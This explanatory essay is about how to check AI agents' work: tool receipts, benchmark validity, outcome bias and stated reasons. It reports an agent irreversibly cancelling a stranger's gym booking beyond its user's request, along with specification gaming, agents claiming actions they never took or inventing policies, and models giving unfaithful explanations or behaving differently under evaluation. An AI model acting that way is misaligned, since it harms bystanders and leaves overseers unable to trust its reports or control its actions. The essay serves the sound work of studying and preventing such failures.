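Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm suggested a question for each, as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The engineer should ask "am I building the product right?" for *verification* and "am I building the right product?" for *validation*.

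Boehm's formal definition of validation is narrower than his question. According to slides from UC Irvine, he defined it as evaluating finished software "to ensure compliance with software requirements". Software could pass that evaluation even if its requirements were wrong. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) avoid this by validating the requirements and the product separately. Engineers check whether the requirements represent the customer's need, and they have typical users operate the product in typical conditions.

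Gates and proof kernels verify in Boehm's sense, but they can't validate. A kernel can therefore accept a correct proof of a formal statement that doesn't express what its author meant. Similarly, a firm whose rule is "verify everything" may check every order against its purchasing policy without asking whether the policy suits the factory.

### Receipts for tool calls

Language models sometimes report actions that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to catch this that takes little computation. The model can only request a tool call. The software around it makes the call and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and facts such as names, prices and dates. The receipt also contains hashes of the tool's input and output, which are short codes that change if the data change. The software signs the receipt with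 a secret key that the model can't access, so the model can't forge one. If the agent then reports finding three emails, code checks that number against the receipt.

Basu tested this on 1,800 scripted responses, two-thirds of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts, and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Real errors may be messier than planted ones. Some agents run on systems where the firm's software has no access to the tool calls, and Basu's system can then only repeat parts of the work, such as fetching the cited web pages again, which caught 78.4% of invented web addresses.

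A receipt helps establish only that the action happened as reported. For example, it can show that a supplier promised a delivery date, but not that the date is realistic.

Even an accurate record of a tool call may not show what changed. In VeriCUA, Sun and colleagues separate evidence of what the agent attempted from evidence of the result. An action log can show that the agent edited a document, but the saved file shows whether the edit survived. A receipt can show that the bank's software accepted a transfer, but the firm needs the bank statement to know that the money left.

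### The letter of a goal

*Specification gaming* means meeting a goal as worded while defeating its purpose, as when the agent told to maximise uptime disabled security updates. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets whenever they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

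An agent can read its instructions correctly and still miss the intended outcome, because people leave out conditions they take for granted. Suppose a firm tells its purchasing agent to reduce the average time between receiving an invoice and paying it. The agent could reject every difficult invoice, so that the supplier has to resend it and the time is counted from the new date. The average would improve while some suppliers waited longer for their money.

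### A place in a gym class

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives a full account. A man was using an agent to book his gym classes. It was built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, and ran on Anthropic's Claude. The agent found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. When the man was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested whether it could cancel the first person's booking, and that this had worked, so he was now third.

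He told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The gym's software blocked users from booking a class or joining a waiting list on another user's behalf, but it had no such check for cancellations. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the list, and apparently nobody told them.

The Next Web reports that the cancellation came before the man asked about the list, in which case no instruction covered it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it afterwards, in which case he had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. The security researcher Florian Roth argued on those grounds that it was misleading to present the case as an agent running loose.

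The public evidence is also thin, consisting of the man's account and the agent's messages. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, adds that the incident took place in April and that the man has since deleted his blog post about it and declined an interview. The software company wouldn't discuss it.

If the account is accurate, the agent reported its action truthfully, and a tool receipt for the cancellation would have been valid. But the agent only partly met the request, since the user wanted first place and got third, and it harmed someone else in the process. The request also failed to express what he wanted. He says he never intended to cancel anyone's place, and he presumably assumed the agent would use the gym's ordinary features.

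The agent's decision was unsound because it tried an irreversible action on a stranger's booking without first establishing that it could restore the booking. The decision would have been just as bad if the stranger had been about to drop out anyway and no harm had followed.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the incident to its earlier warning about specification gaming, and recommended that a person review and approve actions that may affect other users. The journalist Graham Barlow now ends every prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user, and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This improves the specification, but it relies on the agent to recognise which actions are irreversible. A gate that lets the agent cancel only its own user's bookings would be more dependable.

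### What agent tests measure

Developers face the same problem when they test agents, because most tests judge the result by a fixed rule. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the company's database with the state it should be in. OSWorld uses a script to check each desktop task. SWE-bench gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs *unit tests*, short programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. Other tests use a language model as the grader when no simple program can judge the result.

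*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench each score agents with a single rule and have no second rater who could disagree with it. Such a rule can give the same wrong result every time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks for *outcome validity*, meaning that a pass indicates success, and found flaws in seven. It also found flawed tasks in seven of the ten, such as tasks an agent could pass without the ability being tested.

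Tests can reject correct work as well as accept incorrect work. SWE-bench Pro was meant to be a harder and more realistic successor to SWE-bench, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and a review by software engineers found 34.1%. Some tests required details missing from the instructions and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

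For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, and said whether they would accept them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted, without being told which changes were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR measured the AI's results against that figure. Even with this adjustment, they would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. They rejected many for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original problem. The tests rarely failed a change that the maintainers would have accepted. METR also showed them failed changes for 27 problems, and they would have accepted one for only a single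 problem.

The comparison shows how far a specification that looks precise can fall short of what the people behind it want. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected change. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

A test of the final result can also miss problems in how the agent got there. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reran τ-bench's retail and airline tasks with three models. A language model then checked whether what each agent had read, said and done was consistent and followed the company's policy. Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes were what they call *corrupt*, meaning that the database ended up right but the agent had, for example, invented a policy or claimed to have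 done something it hadn't.

Those percentages cover violations that vary widely in seriousness, including leaving a customer's question unanswered. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents. A manual review of 131 cases found recognisable patterns of failure for each model, but also flaws in τ-bench itself, including accidental successes caused by the simulated customer's behaviour.

A firm could use both methods to check its purchasing agent. An experienced buyer could review a sample of the orders that passed every rule, without knowing whether the agent or a colleague had placed them, and code could compare the agent's reports with its tool receipts.

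### Sound decisions and lucky ones

Even a perfect test of results wouldn't show whether a decision was sound. Suppose the factory needs 200 housings and is in no hurry, so X's longer delivery time doesn't matter. X charges $5 less per housing than Y, which saves $1,000. But X misses its promised date on 30% of orders and Y on only 5%, and a late delivery costs the factory $10,000. Lateness therefore costs an average of $3,000 with X and $500 with Y. If we ignore defects, Y is the better choice by an average of $1,500, even after counting X's lower price.

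Yet if the two suppliers' delays are independent, X turns out cheaper on 71.5% of orders, so an agent that picks X will usually appear to have saved money. X costs more only when it is late and Y would have been on time, which happens 28.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.95).

If the agent picks supplier Y and a flood delays the delivery, it may have reported the order truthfully, followed a good specification and decided soundly, and failed only to get the housings delivered on time. If it picks supplier X without looking up X's record and the housings arrive on time, everything has gone right except the decision. A manager who sees only the delivery will probably blame the agent in the first case and praise it in the second.

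Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed that people judge decisions partly by their outcomes. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose heart surgery with an 8% risk of death. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the students knew the same facts about the risk in both versions.

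Another experiment used gambles, so no medical knowledge could be missing. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher when they learned that the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when they learned it would have won (9.3).

Outcomes can also lead people to favour the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. The classmate could use an ordinary deck or one with an unknown mix of colours. In two versions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck is short of red cards. But students became more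 willing to let the classmate choose for them after two wins, and less willing after two losses.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among those who said outcomes shouldn't count.

Baron and Hershey accept a bad result as fair evidence against a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. People can also learn the odds from results when similar decisions recur, so a record of many payments is useful.

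With an agent, the firm can often remove the first of these reasons for relying on the outcome by saving everything the agent read and giving it to a reviewer who doesn't know how the order turned out. The reviewer should also consider what the agent failed to look up. If the agent could have found X's delivery record with one query, not knowing it is no excuse.

### Whether stated reasons reveal an aim

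The purchasing agent may write that it chose Y for Y's delivery record. This explanation is useful because the firm can check the record, and a false claim is a good reason to hold the order. But Y's record can be as good as the agent says without being the reason it chose Y. An agent that followed an instruction hidden in Y's quotation could give the same explanation.

People's accounts of their own judgements have the same weakness. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in their first experiment about the influence of outcomes. Four said they hadn't taken outcomes into account, but all four had rated decisions higher when the outcomes were good.

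Miles Turpin and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2023. They gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Research in 2026 found that models' written reasoning was becoming a weaker guide to what they do.

Those explanations were misleading without any sign of a plan to deceive. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of deliberate deception, and also that an agent may behave differently when someone is evaluating it. An agent's openness doesn't establish what it was trying to do either. The gym agent disclosed the cancellation and called it a test, but it could have sent that message whether it was exploring what the software allowed or trying to get its user a place.

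Metamorphic testing gives better evidence than asking for reasons. If the agent still chooses Y after the firm changes Y's delivery time from four weeks to nine, delivery time wasn't decisive. If it switches, delivery time affected the choice, but the agent's aim is still uncertain, because an agent trained to serve the factory and one trained only to please reviewers could both switch. The firm can use the agent's stated reasons to judge whether a decision was sound, but those reasons are weak evidence of its aim.

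### Late effects, missing comparisons and new wishes

Some effects, such as whether the housings last ten years, can't be observed soon enough to help. The firm could put a sample through ten years of pressure changes in a few weeks. But that test is another specification, and someone must show that it predicts how housings wear in real pumps. A supplier that knows the test can also build housings to pass it.

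Even if the intended effect occurs, the decision may not have caused it. Suppose fewer pumps leak after the firm switches to Y, but the factory also changed its seals that month. To know what the switch achieved, the firm would need to know how many of the same pumps would have leaked with X's housings. Baron and Hershey could tell people what a rejected gamble would have paid because they had invented the gamble. They note that in medicine, people usually don't know what the rejected option would have led to.

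For repeated orders, the firm can divide its purchases between suppliers at random and estimate the average difference in outcomes, but it can't do that when it chooses the site of its only new factory.

Principals also form some wishes only when they see the result. A sales manager may have no opinion about the finish of the housings until the first crate arrives, and then intensely dislike the dull grey. Asking more questions beforehand might not have helped, because the manager had no preference yet. A good checklist could, however, have caught a requirement that the manager had but forgot to mention, such as that one person must be able to lift each housing.

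It would be unfair to call the agent's decision unsound because of a preference that didn't exist when the agent made it. The firm can still call the result unsatisfactory and choose another finish next time. But the agent may influence the manager's preferences. If its summary calls the dull finish robust and industrial, the manager may be happier with it, so the manager's satisfaction is better evidence if they see the housings before reading the summary.

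### Asking first and looking afterwards

Confirming intent beforehand is enough when the principal wants the action itself and can describe it completely. If a clerk who has checked the invoice confirms a payment of $1,150 to a particular account, the firm needs only the bank statement to verify the outcome. Asking first is also essential when an action can't be undone. If the gym agent had asked before cancelling a stranger's booking, its user could have refused, but he learned of the cancellation only by checking afterwards, when it was too late.

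Observing the effect is enough when the principal will recognise a good result, can see it soon, and can easily reverse a bad one. An agent might rearrange the columns in a weekly stock report without asking anyone. If the production manager dislikes the new layout, the agent can restore the old one, and describing the ideal layout in advance would have been harder.

A factory choosing a supplier of pump housings needs to set its requirements beforehand and then check them against samples. The production manager can say what a week's delay costs, how long the housings should last, and which risks are unacceptable. The buyer can then order samples, and the factory can inspect them, fit them to pumps and revise its requirements before anyone signs a contract. NASA similarly advises engineering teams to keep asking whether they are building the right product while changes are still cheap.

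After the first delivery, the firm may know that the agent reported the order accurately, that the order met the manager's stated priorities, and that the housings arrived on time. A reviewer who hasn't seen the result can judge whether the choice was sound. The firm still won't know whether the housings will last ten years or whether X would have been better. Its records should therefore state which of these points someone has established, and when, instead of marking the order "verified".
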